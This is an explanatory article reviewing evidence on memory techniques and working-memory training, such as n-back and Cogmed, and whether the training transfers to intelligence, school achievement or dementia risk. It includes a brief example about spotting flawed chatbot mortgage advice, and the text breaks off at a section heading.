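One student's results can't show what is typical. *Memorization tool bulks up brain's internal connections, scientists say* (Goldman, 2017) describes a larger experiment by researchers in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. They first tested 17 competitors from the World Memory Championships, who recalled almost 71 of 72 words on average, 20 minutes after studying them. A comparison group matched for intelligence recalled about 40.

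The researchers then recruited 51 people who had never used memory techniques and divided them into three groups. One group practised the method of loci for half an hour a day for six weeks. Another spent the same time on a working-memory drill, and the third did no training. According to Alzforum's *Mental Training Evokes Superior Memory, Transforms Brain Networks*, the loci group more than doubled the number of words it could recall and came close to the athletes' scores. It did almost as well four months later. Neither of the other groups made gains like these.

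Each group had only 17 people, but the effect was so large that chance is an unlikely explanation. Effort alone can't explain it either, because the drill group had put in the same effort. However, the test suited the loci group, whose members had practised on lists of words and had instructions to use the technique. The experiment shows that ordinary people can learn the skill, but not that they became better at remembering things they hadn't deliberately placed along a route.

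William Shirer, one of the researchers, said that the athletes report no benefit in everyday life: "They lose their car keys as frequently as you and I do." No one measured this, but it is plausible. People lose their keys because they weren't paying attention when they put them down, and a memory technique they have to decide to use won't help with that.

### How n-back training works

The drill in that experiment was n-back, in which a person says whether each item in a series matches the one n steps earlier. In 2-back, a series of seven letters might go like this:

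| Letter | Letter two steps earlier | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| K | none | – |
| T | none | – |
| K | K | Yes |
| P | T | No |
| C | K | No |
| P | P | Yes |
| P | C | No |

The last P is easy to mistake for a match because the person heard another P one step earlier, instead of two. In 3-back it would be a match. With every new letter, the person has to drop an old one and remember the new order, which is why psychologists use the task to exercise working memory. In the dual version, people track the letters and the position of a square that jumps around a screen at the same time.

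In *Unraveling the Link Between n‐Back Working Memory and Algebraic Ability in Adolescents*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained students with a free program that adjusts the difficulty after each block of about 20 items. The score is the number of matches a person catches, divided by the total of catches, misses and false alarms. Suppose a block contains ten matches. Someone who catches eight with no false alarms scores 8 out of 10, or 80 per cent, which is just enough to move up from 2-back to 3-back. Two false alarms would lower that score to 8 out of 12, or 67 per cent, and the person would stay at 2-back. After three blocks below 50 per cent, the program makes the task easier.

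The rule keeps everyone working near their limit. Over 20 days of training, the average level of 28 students rose from 1.87 to 3.65. As with Faloon's digits, the improvement on the trained task was large.

Some evidence suggests that n-back training slightly improves performance on tasks people haven't practised. *Dual n-back working memory training evinces superior transfer effects* reports a trial in which both n-back and the method of loci raised people's digit span, which neither group had practised. The n-back group, unlike the loci group, also became faster at noticing changes in a display. But the comparison group did no training, so people's expectation of improving may explain some of these gains.

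### Three explanations of transfer

The oldest explanation dates from 1901, when the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth argued that practising one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements. They meant specific things a person learns, but later versions also count mental processes, as von Bastian, Belleville and colleagues explain in *Mechanisms Underlying Training-Induced Cognitive Change* (2022). Zamarreño, Mateos and Valentín (2024) tested this idea with 55 people over 60 in *Working memory training improves episodic memory in older people*. They predicted that training would help with memory tests that required the same deliberate searching of memory as the training task, and the trained group improved more on those tests.

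It is hard to know which elements matter before seeing the results. Repeating digits and repeating letters seem like almost the same task, but Faloon improved only with digits. In hindsight, the element that mattered was the large stock of running times he knew. If researchers can always find a missing element after the fact, their theory can explain any result, so von Bastian and colleagues want models that set out the steps of each task in advance. One such model predicts that people who practise switching between two tasks learn to prepare for the next task before it appears, and should therefore improve at other tasks in which preparation helps. The evidence for this wider improvement is mixed.

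Chase and Ericsson argue that experts remember more because they know more about the material. A chess master who sees a board for five seconds can replace nearly all 32 pieces, while a novice manages three or four. The master recognises familiar patterns and remembers each one as a chunk. On this view, memory improves only for material the person knows about, which fits Faloon's results. It explains less about n-back, since a random series of letters and squares contains few patterns worth learning.

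Von Bastian and colleagues' own explanation, which covers both kinds of training, distinguishes capacity, the total mental resources a person has, from efficiency, how well the person uses them. Someone training to lift heavy objects might build more muscle, which would help with almost anything heavy, or learn to use a lever, which helps only where there is room for it. If training increased working memory capacity, people should improve at every task that depends on working memory.

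Von Bastian and colleagues found near transfer only on tests that used the same materials or the same format as the training, although *Toward a Science of Effective Cognitive Training* treats near transfer as beyond dispute. Training often produced no gain even on other working memory tests if they looked different. Von Bastian and colleagues conclude that training mostly improves efficiency, with little convincing evidence that it raises capacity.

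Klingberg, the neuroscientist behind Cogmed, would disagree, since his group interpreted children's slow later improvement as growth in capacity. But slow gains can also come from a better method, as Faloon improved steadily for two years with no sign that his capacity had grown. Gains can also fade. According to Chase and Ericsson, a class of kindergarten children in 1925 raised their average digit span from 4.3 to 6.4 with 78 days of practice, then lost the whole gain within five months.

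Brain scans haven't settled the question. In the experiment Goldman describes, the loci group's brain activity at rest came to resemble the athletes'. The scans measured how closely activity in different regions was coordinated, so they don't show that the technique "bulks up" connections, as the headline claims. *Newly trained navigation and verbal memory skills in humans elicit changes*, a 2025 study of people who learned a version of the method of loci, found changes in the networks they used for the task but none in the structure of their brains. This fits better with efficiency, although von Bastian and colleagues warn that no single brain measure can distinguish the two.

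Gains in efficiency sometimes extend beyond the trained task. A step that becomes automatic leaves more attention for everything else, and a good strategy can help with many tasks if people realise that it applies. Some programs for older adults therefore teach when to use a memory technique as well as how. Von Bastian and colleagues report that encouraging people to try their strategies in different situations produced transfer.

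### Why a correlation doesn't mean that training will work

People with better working memory tend to be better at mathematics, reasoning and much else. Li and colleagues found this correlation too, but they also found that training working memory did not improve those other abilities.

The researchers first gave n-back and algebra tests to tenth-grade students at a Chinese high school. Among the 193 students analysed, n-back scores had a correlation of 0.20 with solving equations and 0.28 with solving word problems. The second correlation means that n-back scores could account for about 8 per cent of the differences in word-problem scores. The link remained after the researchers controlled for scores on a short version of Raven's matrices.

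They then randomly assigned 79 university students to three groups. One did the adaptive n-back training for 30 to 45 minutes a day, on 20 days over five weeks. Another did n-back that stayed at the easiest level, and the third did no training. The students took algebra tests before and after. On word problems with two unknowns, the adaptive group solved 4.3 more than before, the easy group 4.5 more and the untrained group 4.3 more. All three groups presumably improved because they had seen this kind of test before.

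The results for equations with two unknowns show how a false finding can arise. The adaptive group solved 4.5 more than before, the easy group 1.3 more, and the students who did no training 6.5 more. Without the untrained group, the researchers might have concluded that hard training improves algebra. Something apparently held the easy group back, perhaps boredom or just chance.

The experiment was small enough that Li and colleagues could have missed a modest benefit. Von Bastian and colleagues calculated that a trial with 30 people in each group would detect a true effect of 0.5 only about half the time. The university students may also have already had enough working memory for this sort of algebra. Still, among those who did the adaptive training, students who started at a higher n-back level did better at algebra. Raising everyone's level, however, didn't improve their algebra scores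 any more than doing nothing.

One reason could be that something else, such as thinking speed, affects both abilities. The n-back task ran at a fixed pace, and one of the algebra tests gave students two minutes for 60 equations. Someone who thinks quickly would do well at both, but learning n-back wouldn't make them think more quickly in general.

It's also possible that working memory does help with algebra but that training raised only the n-back score. The students may have learned to do n-back more efficiently without gaining any of the capacity that algebra needs. Li and colleagues favour this explanation, and independent evidence supports the first part of it. People get worse at arithmetic when they have to hold other things in mind, so working memory almost certainly matters for mathematics.

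### What this means for judging an AI's argument

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they will probably move house in two years. Several messages later, it recommends a five-year mortgage with a large fee for repaying it early. The person needs to notice that the advice conflicts with their plans. None of these experiments tested anything like this, but the explanations of transfer lead to different predictions about what would help the person notice.

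If transfer depends on shared elements, the best way to get better at finding conflicts in advice is to practise finding them. N-back should help very little, because although it also involves comparing something new with something earlier, people only have to check whether two letters seen a few seconds apart match. Noticing that a fee conflicts with a plan to move requires understanding what both mean, since they look nothing alike.

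If Chase and Ericsson are right about expertise, a mortgage adviser would spot the problem at once, because a fixed term with an exit fee is a familiar pattern that would prompt them to ask how long the borrower will stay. That expertise wouldn't help the adviser judge the same chatbot's advice about a rash. Memory techniques could help people learn the facts of a subject, but someone who had only memorised a list of mortgage terms would understand far less than an adviser does.

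Greater capacity would help with both the mortgage and the rash, since a person could keep more of the conversation in mind while weighing the latest message. The case for general brain training depends on this change, but it is the one with the least evidence. Even if training increased capacity, the benefit might be small in a written chat, where people can scroll up and reread what they said. It would matter more with a voice assistant.

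If training improves efficiency, people who drill n-back will get better at n-back but read mortgage advice no differently. They would gain more from practising a routine they can use on the advice itself, such as comparing every recommendation with what they originally asked for, until it becomes automatic. The practice should cover medical, legal and financial questions, because people don't reliably carry a strategy over to situations where they haven't tried it.

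## Does working-memory training raise general intelligence?

Working-memory training probably doesn't raise general intelligence noticeably. The most favourable recent estimate, for tasks like n-back, is about two IQ points, and some or all of that may be due to how researchers ran the trials. Working-memory training is a fair test of whether brain training can have broad effects, because the link between working memory and intelligence gave psychologists good reason to expect it to help.

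### The experiment that started the dispute

In *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008) asked young adults to practise dual n-back for about 25 minutes a day. Four groups trained for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days on a program that got harder as they improved. Most participants took a fluid intelligence test before and after, either the advanced version of Raven's matrices or the similar Bochumer Matrizen-Test. Each trained group had a control group that took the tests at the same times but did not train in between.

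The trained groups improved more on the intelligence tests. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) reports that training explained 7 per cent of the variation in scores, which corresponds to an effect size of roughly 0.5, or about eight IQ points. Jaeggi and colleagues also found that people who trained for longer gained more. Even 19 days of practice took less than eight hours in total, and many psychologists had thought that fluid intelligence hardly changes after childhood. In the University of Michigan press release *Brain-training to improve memory boosts fluid intelligence* (2008), Jaeggi and Buschkuehl suggested that the findings could be "highly relevant to applications in education".

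The experiment had several weaknesses. The control groups did nothing, so the trained groups may have done better because they had put in weeks of effort and expected to improve. The gain was on one kind of test, so people might have got better at completing visual patterns but not at reasoning in general. It was also unclear how long the gain would last.

The memory results were odd too. The trained groups improved at repeating digits but not at reading span, a harder test in which people remember items while judging whether sentences make sense. Their intelligence scores rose, but there was little sign of the increase in working memory capacity that was supposed to cause the rise.

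### Failed replications

Thompson, Waskom and colleagues (2013), in *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, repeated the experiment with better controls. They paired people by age, sex and score on Raven's matrices, then randomly assigned one of each pair to dual n-back and the other to tracking several moving objects at once. Both groups trained for about 40 minutes on each of 20 days, more than anyone in the 2008 study had done. A third group did no training.

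Both trained groups got much better at their own task, and people who came back six months later had kept their gains. Neither group improved on the other tests any more than the untrained group did. Two of those tests involved completing patterns, and their average scores show how easily a small trial can mislead:

| Group | People | Raven's, before | Raven's, after | Wechsler matrices, before | Wechsler matrices, after |
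|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual n-back | 20 | 13.3 | 13.2 | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| Object tracking | 19 | 13.6 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 14.7 |
| No training | 19 | 13.3 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.7 |

On Raven's matrices, the n-back group did very slightly worse after a month of training. But the untrained group's score fell further, so a study with only those two groups and that test would have found a benefit of about 0.2. On the Wechsler matrices, the n-back group improved less than either of the other groups. If n-back had raised intelligence, both tests should have shown a benefit.

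Other teams had similar results. Hagemann and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Chooi and L. A. Thompson, in which people trained on dual n-back for 8 or 20 days. Those who trained for 20 days improved by 44 per cent on the task, but their scores on Raven's matrices fell slightly. In a 2013 trial by Redick and colleagues, one group trained on n-back while a comparison group practised searching for targets on a screen. Everyone took eight tests of fluid intelligence, and the n-back group's scores fell on six. *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults* (Lawlor-Savage and Goghari, 2016) reports a study of 57 people aged 30 to 60, which also found no gain in fluid intelligence.

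More practice might not have helped these people. Jaeggi and colleagues had found larger gains with longer training, but Watrin and colleagues (2021) found no evidence of transfer to intelligence after two years of training. Their study is listed in the *'DNB' directory*, the writer Gwern's bibliography of dual n-back research.

Together, these trials make it very unlikely that a few weeks of n-back training raises IQ by eight points. They are weaker evidence against a gain of two points, which any one of them could easily have missed.

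### Two conclusions from much the same evidence

To look for small effects, researchers combine trials in a meta-analysis, which averages their results and gives larger trials more weight. In 2015, Au and colleagues, including Jaeggi and Buschkuehl, combined trials of n-back training in younger adults and found a small but reliable gain in fluid intelligence.

A year later, Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) reached the opposite conclusion in *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence*. They combined 145 comparisons between trained and control groups from 87 publications, covering all kinds of working-memory training. Compared with active control groups, trained people did much better on tasks like the ones they had practised (an effect size of about 0.8) and somewhat better on other working-memory tests (about 0.3), but the average effect on reasoning,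 verbal ability, reading and arithmetic was below 0.1.

Melby-Lervåg and colleagues also found that the trials with larger gains in working memory did not have larger gains in the other abilities tested. This is some evidence against the theory behind the training, because if better working memory makes people more intelligent, the trials that improved it most should have raised intelligence most.

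The two teams' figures for n-back differed less than their conclusions did. *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, the report of another trial that found no benefit, gives Melby-Lervåg and colleagues' results for n-back alone. The effect on adults' nonverbal reasoning was 0.26 compared with people who did nothing and 0.15 compared with active controls. Even the lower figure was statistically significant, so the sceptics' own analysis gave some support to the optimists.

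The sceptics doubted that the average effect reflected real improvement. The five largest effects behind it all came from trials with fewer than 20 people per group and a single test of reasoning. In four of the five, the control group's scores fell by more than the trained group's rose. Thompson's untrained group also scored lower on Raven's matrices the second time. Nobody has a good explanation for why a month without training should make people worse at these tests, so the drops were most likely due to chance or to people not trying as hard on the retest, and neither would mean that the training worked.

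Au's result may be just as fragile. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues report in *Working memory training does not enhance older adults' cognitive skills* that a reanalysis of Au's data gives an effect of around zero compared with active control groups.

### How a useless program can seem to work

Suppose a training program has no effect on intelligence. Ten research teams each give it to 20 people and compare them with 20 others who do nothing, testing everyone before and after with a test scored on the same scale as IQ. Both groups gain an average of three points because they have seen this sort of puzzle before. The trained people gain another two because they expect to have improved and so try harder. Their average rises from 100 to 105, and the others' average rises from 100 to 103.

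In trials this small, results will vary a lot by chance. The ten teams might find that the trained group gained −5, −3, −1, 0, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9 points more than the control group. These average 2 points, an effect size of 0.13.

Now suppose that the two teams with the worst results, −5 and −3, never publish them. The other eight results average 3.5 points. If the teams had used active control groups with the same expectations, every result would have been two points lower, and the average of all ten would have been zero:

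| What a reader sees | Average advantage | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Active controls, all ten trials | 0 points | 0 |
| Passive controls, all ten trials | 2 points | 0.13 |
| Passive controls, two worst trials missing | 3.5 points | 0.23 |

No one in this example has cheated. A reader of the eight published papers will see six positive results, one zero and one slightly negative, and may reasonably conclude that the program works for most people.

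The invented numbers are close to sceptics' estimates. The psychologists Fernand Gobet and Giovanni Sala, who have done many of the meta-analyses in this field, estimate in *Cognitive training* that expectation and other placebo effects add as much as 0.15 or 0.20 to the apparent broad benefits of working-memory training. They estimate that the absence of unpublished results adds another 0.05 to 0.10. Together, these could account for all of the 0.26 advantage that n-back trainees show over people who did nothing.

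### How much does expectation matter?

In the best-known study of the placebo effect in brain training, Foroughi and colleagues (2016) recruited people with two flyers. According to Cosmos' *Is brain training a sham?*, one advertised a study of "brain training and cognitive enhancement" and said working memory training could increase fluid intelligence. The other offered course credit and didn't mention the study's purpose. Both groups did the same hour of training. The next day, people who had answered the brain-training flyer scored the equivalent of five to ten IQ points higher than before, while the others did not improve.

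An hour of exercises is very unlikely to have raised anyone's intelligence, so the gain almost certainly had another cause. Expectation is one possibility, but people also chose which flyer to answer. Someone attracted by the promise of a sharper mind may try harder on a second test than someone who came for course credit, whatever the flyer led them to expect. Foroughi told George Mason University, in *Positive Results From Brain Training Programs May Stem From Placebo Effects*, that the findings "do not invalidate previous work".

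Other evidence for a placebo effect is weak. *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects* describes the few studies on working-memory training as small and inconsistent. The review *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement* covers some experiments in which expectation improved test scores, and others in which people only believed they had done better. In one of the latter, people heard a tone that supposedly helped or harmed their thinking. It strongly affected how well they thought they had performed but had no effect on their actual performance. Gwern's bibliography also lists a 2021 paper by Vodyanyk and colleagues titled *No Evidence for Expectation Effects in Cognitive Training Tasks*.

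Foroughi's figure of five to ten points is therefore probably too high, since even the estimate from Gobet and Sala, who are sceptics, comes to no more than three. An active control group is still useful because trained people also differ in other ways from people who stay at home. They get used to concentrating on a screen, get to know the researchers, and may care more about the final test after 20 sessions.

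Optimists dispute that the choice of control group matters. In 2020 Au and colleagues compared active and passive control groups across many studies and found no meaningful difference. Gobet and Sala object that Au and colleagues counted some trials more than once, because they combined meta-analyses that covered the same studies, and that they mixed tests that resembled the training with tests that didn't. Gobet and Sala find little or no placebo effect on tests similar to the training, so including those tests would hide a placebo effect on the less similar ones.

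The two sides also disagree about what counts as an active control group. In nearly all of more than ten studies, a laboratory in Padua has reported medium to large benefits from its working-memory program for older adults, including on tests unlike the training. Its control groups often filled in questionnaires about their lives, which takes time but isn't mentally demanding. When other researchers compared the same program with a difficult visual search task, they found small gains on memory tests and none on other tests.

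### Pooling the meta-analyses

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) is a second-order meta-analysis, which combines the results of meta-analyses the way an ordinary meta-analysis combines the results of trials. It averages the mean effects from each meta-analysis and estimates whether they differ by more than chance would produce. It included 14 meta-analyses with 21,968 participants, covering working-memory training, video games, music, chess and exergames (computer games that involve physical exercise).

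Before correction, the average effects on abilities unlike those trained ranged from 0.04 to 0.19 standard deviations, depending on the program and age group. When the researchers counted only trials with active control groups and adjusted for results that had probably gone unpublished, the range shrank to between −0.03 and 0.02, or less than half an IQ point in either direction. Gains on memory tests remained after the same corrections.

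These figures are the best single argument against the idea that brain training raises intelligence, but they have limits. Sala and Gobet carried out many of the original meta-analyses themselves, so this check isn't fully independent. Too few chess trials had active control groups to support a firm conclusion about chess. The researchers also made both corrections at once, so the figures don't show how much each one reduced the original effect.

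#### Cogmed's results

Cogmed, a commercial program Klingberg helped create, has been tested in more trials than most memory-training programs. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019) covers 50 studies with 3,059 participants. The effect size was 0.57 on memory tests that closely resembled Cogmed's exercises and 0.25 on other memory tests. On tests of intelligence, attention, language and mathematics, it was 0.05, which was not significantly different from zero. The effect on these broader tests was also 0.05 at follow-up, so there was no sign that broad benefits needed time to appear.

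Other reviews of working-memory training show a similar pattern, with smaller effects on tests that are less like the training:

| Meta-analysis | Trained or very similar tasks | Other memory tests | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melby-Lervåg and colleagues, active controls | about 0.8 | about 0.3 | below 0.1 |
| Sala and colleagues, adults over 60 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.12 (−0.01 with active controls) |
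| Aksayli and colleagues, Cogmed | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Even some of the 0.25 for Cogmed may not be due to the training. The figure was higher among children, at 0.46, but the trained children had started with lower scores on these tests than the control groups, and unusually low scores tend to rise even without training. Aksayli and colleagues think this explains much of the trained children's apparent advantage.

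Their results conflict with earlier, more favourable reviews of Cogmed, including one that Klingberg co-wrote. That review looked at how inattentive people were in daily life, as rated by themselves or others. Aksayli and colleagues left such ratings out because a parent who knows that a child has spent five weeks on a training program may well see an improvement. The decision is reasonable, but it means they can't rule out changes in everyday behaviour that tests don't capture. Their search also ended in December 2017, before the German school trial that Klingberg cites was published.

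*Cogmed cognitive training for working memory* (Paradela, 2025) combined 11 randomised trials and found that adults had better working memory immediately after training. Two to six months later, only a small benefit for verbal material remained.

### Do some programs work better than others?

Defenders of cognitive training reply that averages like these mix good programs with bad ones. In 2019 Green and 47 other researchers argued that each type of training differs from all others and "thus will generate different patterns of effects". On this view, averaging the effects of n-back, chess and music lessons can't show whether any one of them works. They also argued that studies had used such different methods that their results were hard to compare, and called for larger, more rigorous studies and more funding for them.

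Gobet and Sala answer that researchers can test this claim against the evidence. Results vary from trial to trial because each trial tests different people. If the programs' effects truly differ, results should vary more than this sampling error alone would produce. Meta-analysts estimate the excess, which they call true heterogeneity. Sala and colleagues found almost none for abilities unlike the training, and after the two corrections the estimate was zero.

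Gobet and Sala use an example from a statistics textbook by Schmidt and Hunter to show how convincing random patterns can look. A computer generated the results of 30 studies of whether people who like their jobs are more committed to their employers. It used a single true correlation of 0.33, with about 40 people per study on average, and labelled the organisations large or small at random. The studies' correlations ran from −0.10 to 0.56, and 19 of them were statistically significant. The link seemed more reliable in large organisations, where 83 per cent of the studies found it, than in small ones, where half did. A researcher who didn't know how the data were made could easily build a theory on that difference.

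So chance is enough to explain why some trials of n-back succeed and others fail, and the explanation doesn't need to involve the participants' age, the length of the sessions or the design of the game. Chance seems to account for most of the disagreement in the field, so anyone who says that a particular program is special needs to show it in new trials.

But finding no true heterogeneity is weaker evidence than it sounds when the trials are small. In the invented example above, ten trials of a useless program gave results from −5 to 9 points. If one of those trials had tested a program with a real effect of a point or two, nobody could have told from the results. Gobet and Sala's statement that "far-transfer effects do not exist" therefore goes further than their data, which show that broad effects are very small on average and don't vary much.

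#### Do some people benefit more?

A related defence is that training helps only some people. Jaeggi (2011) trained schoolchildren on a working memory game and found that only those who improved considerably at the game did better on tests of fluid intelligence. They also gained more than a control group that practised general knowledge.

However, the researchers could only identify these children after the training. A child who improves a lot at a dull game may be more motivated, or may have been tired on the first day, and either would also raise the child's other scores. The fair comparison is with children in the control group who would have improved as much at the game, but nobody knows who they were.

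Working-memory training could raise intelligence in a small group of people, but there is no good evidence that such a group exists or any way for people to find out beforehand whether they belong to it. Gobet and Sala argue that if the average effect is zero and some people benefit, training must make others less intelligent, which is absurd. Their argument works only if the average is exactly zero, and researchers don't know that it is. If one person in five gained three IQ points and everyone else gained nothing, the average effect would be 0.04 standard deviations, which existing trials can't distinguish from zero. For Cogmed, the plausible range is −0.02 to 0.11.

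### The 2026 result for n-back

*The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that programs differ. It separates two kinds of working-memory training. In span tasks, as in many of Cogmed's exercises, people recall a series of items they have seen or heard. In updating tasks, such as n-back, they have to keep replacing old items with new ones. Fu and colleagues thought the more demanding kind might have wider effects. They included only healthy people and only programs that got harder as people improved.

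Training on updating tasks had an effect of 0.12 on outcomes other than working memory, based on 35 studies, with a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.19. Training on span tasks had an effect of 0.008, based on 11 studies. If the difference is real, it would help explain why Au, who looked only at n-back, was more optimistic than Melby-Lervåg, who combined n-back with span training.

The difference may not be real, though. If the two kinds of training were equally effective, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 8 times in 100 (p = 0.076). The two effects could be equal even though only one was clearly above zero, because the plausible range for span tasks goes up to 0.12, which is the estimate for updating.

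An effect of 0.12 would be 1.8 IQ points, enough to lift someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. But Fu and colleagues haven't shown that n-back raises IQ by that much. Their 0.12 is an average over many outcomes, including thinking speed, mathematics and school achievement, so only part of it concerns intelligence. They report a similar pattern for intelligence tests alone, but a higher score on those could mean that people had become better at one type of puzzle. To demonstrate a gain in intelligence, researchers would need to find improvement on several quite different tests, and Redick found no such pattern across eight tests.

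The type of control group is a bigger problem. Fu and colleagues accepted trials with any control group, and their main analysis doesn't separate active from passive ones. This matters because in Sala and colleagues' review of older adults, the effect on other abilities was also 0.12, but it fell to −0.01 when the researchers looked only at active controls. Fu and colleagues found no sign of missing studies, but they checked only the results for transfer from one memory task to another, not those for other abilities.

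The span-training results are a real difficulty for the placebo explanation. People who did span training presumably also expected to improve, and put in weeks of effort, yet they gained nothing. If expectation and effort produced the 0.12 for n-back, they should have produced something similar for span tasks. This evidence would be stronger if there were more than 11 studies of span training, and if both sets of trials had used active control groups equally often. Melby-Lervåg's 0.15 for n-back against active controls also supports the optimists' view, although it depends on those small trials in which the control groups' scores fell.

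The new analysis doesn't support Jaeggi's original finding that more training brings more intelligence. Fu and colleagues tested the effect of training time only on transfer between memory tasks, and found that longer training didn't bring larger gains. They add that earlier meta-analyses, including Au's, found no reliable link between the amount of training and its wider effects. If n-back does add a point or two, people can't expect to add more by training longer.

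Researchers could settle whether the 0.12 effect is real, but they would need much larger trials than they have usually run. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small, a trial would need about 1,100 people in each group, or perhaps 650 if the researchers made good use of scores from before the training. Thompson and colleagues had about 20 in each group. The 55 studies in Fu and colleagues' main analysis had 3,492 participants in total.

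## Which trials found lasting benefits beyond the trained task?

The best evidence of lasting, wider benefits comes from a trial in German primary schools. Six- and seven-year-olds who had used Cogmed were better at geometry and at controlling their impulses a year later. The trial is stronger than most in this field, but it included only 31 classes in one city, so other researchers need to repeat it. Headlines have overstated a more widely reported finding from another trial, that brain training reduces dementia 20 years later. Neither trial included healthy adults of working age.

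### Cogmed in German classrooms

Berger, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills*, studied 572 first-graders in Mainz. They randomly chose 15 classes to use Cogmed for about half an hour a day on 25 consecutive school days, while 16 classes carried on as usual. Every school had at least two classes in the trial, so they could compare trained and untrained children within the same school.

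The children trained in the first or second lesson of the day, in place of their usual maths or German. They missed 25 lessons, so the training had to do better than ordinary teaching to show any benefit. Their teacher introduced it like any other new topic, and the children didn't know they were in an experiment. The people who ran the tests didn't know which classes had trained. Foundations, universities and research councils paid for the trial and had no part in analysing it.

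On a visual working-memory task unlike the Cogmed exercises, the trained children were ahead by 0.40 to 0.46 standard deviations at every test over the following year. That alone is unusual, given that the kindergarten class of 1925 lost its improved digit span within five months. The effects on other abilities took longer to appear:

| Test | 4–5 weeks after training | 6 months | 12–13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
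| Geometry | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Raven's matrices | not significant | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Impulse control | not significant | not significant | 0.33 |
| Reading | not significant | not significant | 0.23 |
| Arithmetic | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Sustained attention | no effect | no effect | no effect |

In the test of impulse control, children had to press a button quickly for almost every symbol they saw but hold back when a particular one appeared. The figures in the table show how often they pressed the button by mistake.

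Three years after the training, the researchers asked parents which kind of secondary school their child would attend. German children move to secondary school at about ten, and in this part of the country they can choose an academic, a mixed or a non-academic track. Children who had been given the 25 half-hour training sessions were 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track. Among untrained children, 86 per cent of those whose mothers had a university degree took that track, compared with 54 per cent of the rest, a gap twice as large as the apparent effect of the training.

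### Why the gains might grow

Berger and colleagues explain the delay with an idea from the economics of childhood, that skills children already have help them acquire new ones. A child who can hold slightly more of a teacher's explanation in mind would learn too little extra in a month for a test to detect, but the small gains would add up over a year of lessons. On this account, working-memory training improves geometry indirectly, by helping children learn more from their geometry lessons.

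The same idea could explain why reading improved last. First-graders are still learning their letters, and a better working memory does little to help a child who is struggling to work out a single word. Once children can read words easily, they need working memory to remember the beginning of a sentence when they reach the end.

The arithmetic result is harder to explain, because adding several numbers also requires remembering intermediate results. Berger and colleagues point out that eight of the ten Cogmed exercises used visual material, which is probably more relevant to geometry. Arithmetic also takes up about 70 per cent of first-grade maths lessons, so the trained children probably missed more arithmetic than any other part of maths. They didn't fall behind, which is somewhat encouraging.

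The training may also have changed the class, as well as the individual child. German primary-school children usually keep the same classmates and teacher for four years. If a few children become less impulsive, everyone can get more done, and the teacher may start to expect more. A child who did the same exercises alone at home wouldn't get this benefit.

If gains do take a year to appear, most researchers would have missed them, because they stop testing after a few months. This is a reasonable reply to the discouraging averages from other trials. Aksayli and colleagues found an effect of only 0.05 on broader abilities in follow-up tests of Cogmed, but those follow-ups may have been too short. However, the argument makes the theory harder to disprove, since its defenders can always say that a failed trial should have lasted longer.

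### How much one trial can show

The researchers assigned whole classes, so the number of classes matters more than the number of children. Each class has one teacher for almost every subject. If the trained classes happened to have slightly better teachers, their pupils would have pulled further ahead each year even if Cogmed did nothing, which is roughly the pattern Berger and colleagues found.

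They widened their margin of error to allow for this kind of luck. After a correction for the small number of classes, the effect on school choice was still statistically significant (p = 0.026), but its plausible range is about 2 to 29 percentage points. The arithmetic results are also evidence against better teachers as the explanation, because better teachers should have improved arithmetic too.

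The analysis of school choice included only 393 of the 572 children, because some families had moved away or didn't answer the survey. The children who remained had higher scores on average. However, the missing families probably don't explain the result, because the trained and untrained groups lost almost equal shares of children. When the researchers gave more weight to children like those who had dropped out, the effect was 17 points instead of 16.

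The evidence on intelligence is weaker. Researchers who test many abilities several times will find some differences by chance. When Berger and colleagues corrected for this, the effect on reading was no longer significant. Under the strictest correction they tried, the effect on Raven's matrices wasn't significant either. That effect would equal 3.6 IQ points, but it comes from a single test of visual patterns, taken by children who had spent five weeks on mostly visual exercises.

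The comparison classes had normal lessons and no placebo activity. The trained children used computers and had a research assistant in the room, and the researchers accept that this extra attention may have contributed to the gains. They doubt that it mattered much, because excitement about computers should have raised scores immediately and in every subject, whereas the gains came late and in particular subjects. This is a good argument against a simple placebo effect, but a less convincing one against a slow change in how teachers treated their classes, since the teachers knew who had trained.

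The researchers also tested whether children who started with poor working memory gained more, and found no consistent difference. So the trial doesn't support limiting the training to those children.

Berger and colleagues write that the size of the effects surprised them. A second trial would probably find smaller effects, as often happens with surprising results, but even half the effect on geometry would be impressive for 25 half-hours of training. The most useful replication would include many more classes and give the comparison classes some other new computer activity.

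### Speed training and dementia

The other famous trial, ACTIVE (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly), began in 1998, when American researchers recruited 2,802 people aged 65 or over in six metropolitan areas. They randomly assigned people to training in memory, reasoning or speed, or to a control group that had no contact with trainers. The memory group learned techniques for remembering words and stories, and the reasoning group practised finding the pattern in a series.

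Michigan Public's *This form of mental exercise may cut dementia risk for decades* (2026) describes the current commercial version of the speed group's computer exercise. A car or truck flashes in the centre of the screen while a road sign appears near the edge. The person has to say which vehicle it was and where the sign appeared. As people improve, the two vehicles become harder to tell apart and distractions appear around them.

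All three kinds of training consisted of ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five or six weeks. The researchers randomly selected some of the people who had completed at least eight sessions and offered them booster sessions, which are short repeats of the training. These people could attend up to four boosters after 11 months and four more after 35 months. Someone who attended every session, including the boosters, trained for about 20 hours over three years.

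#### What lasted for ten years

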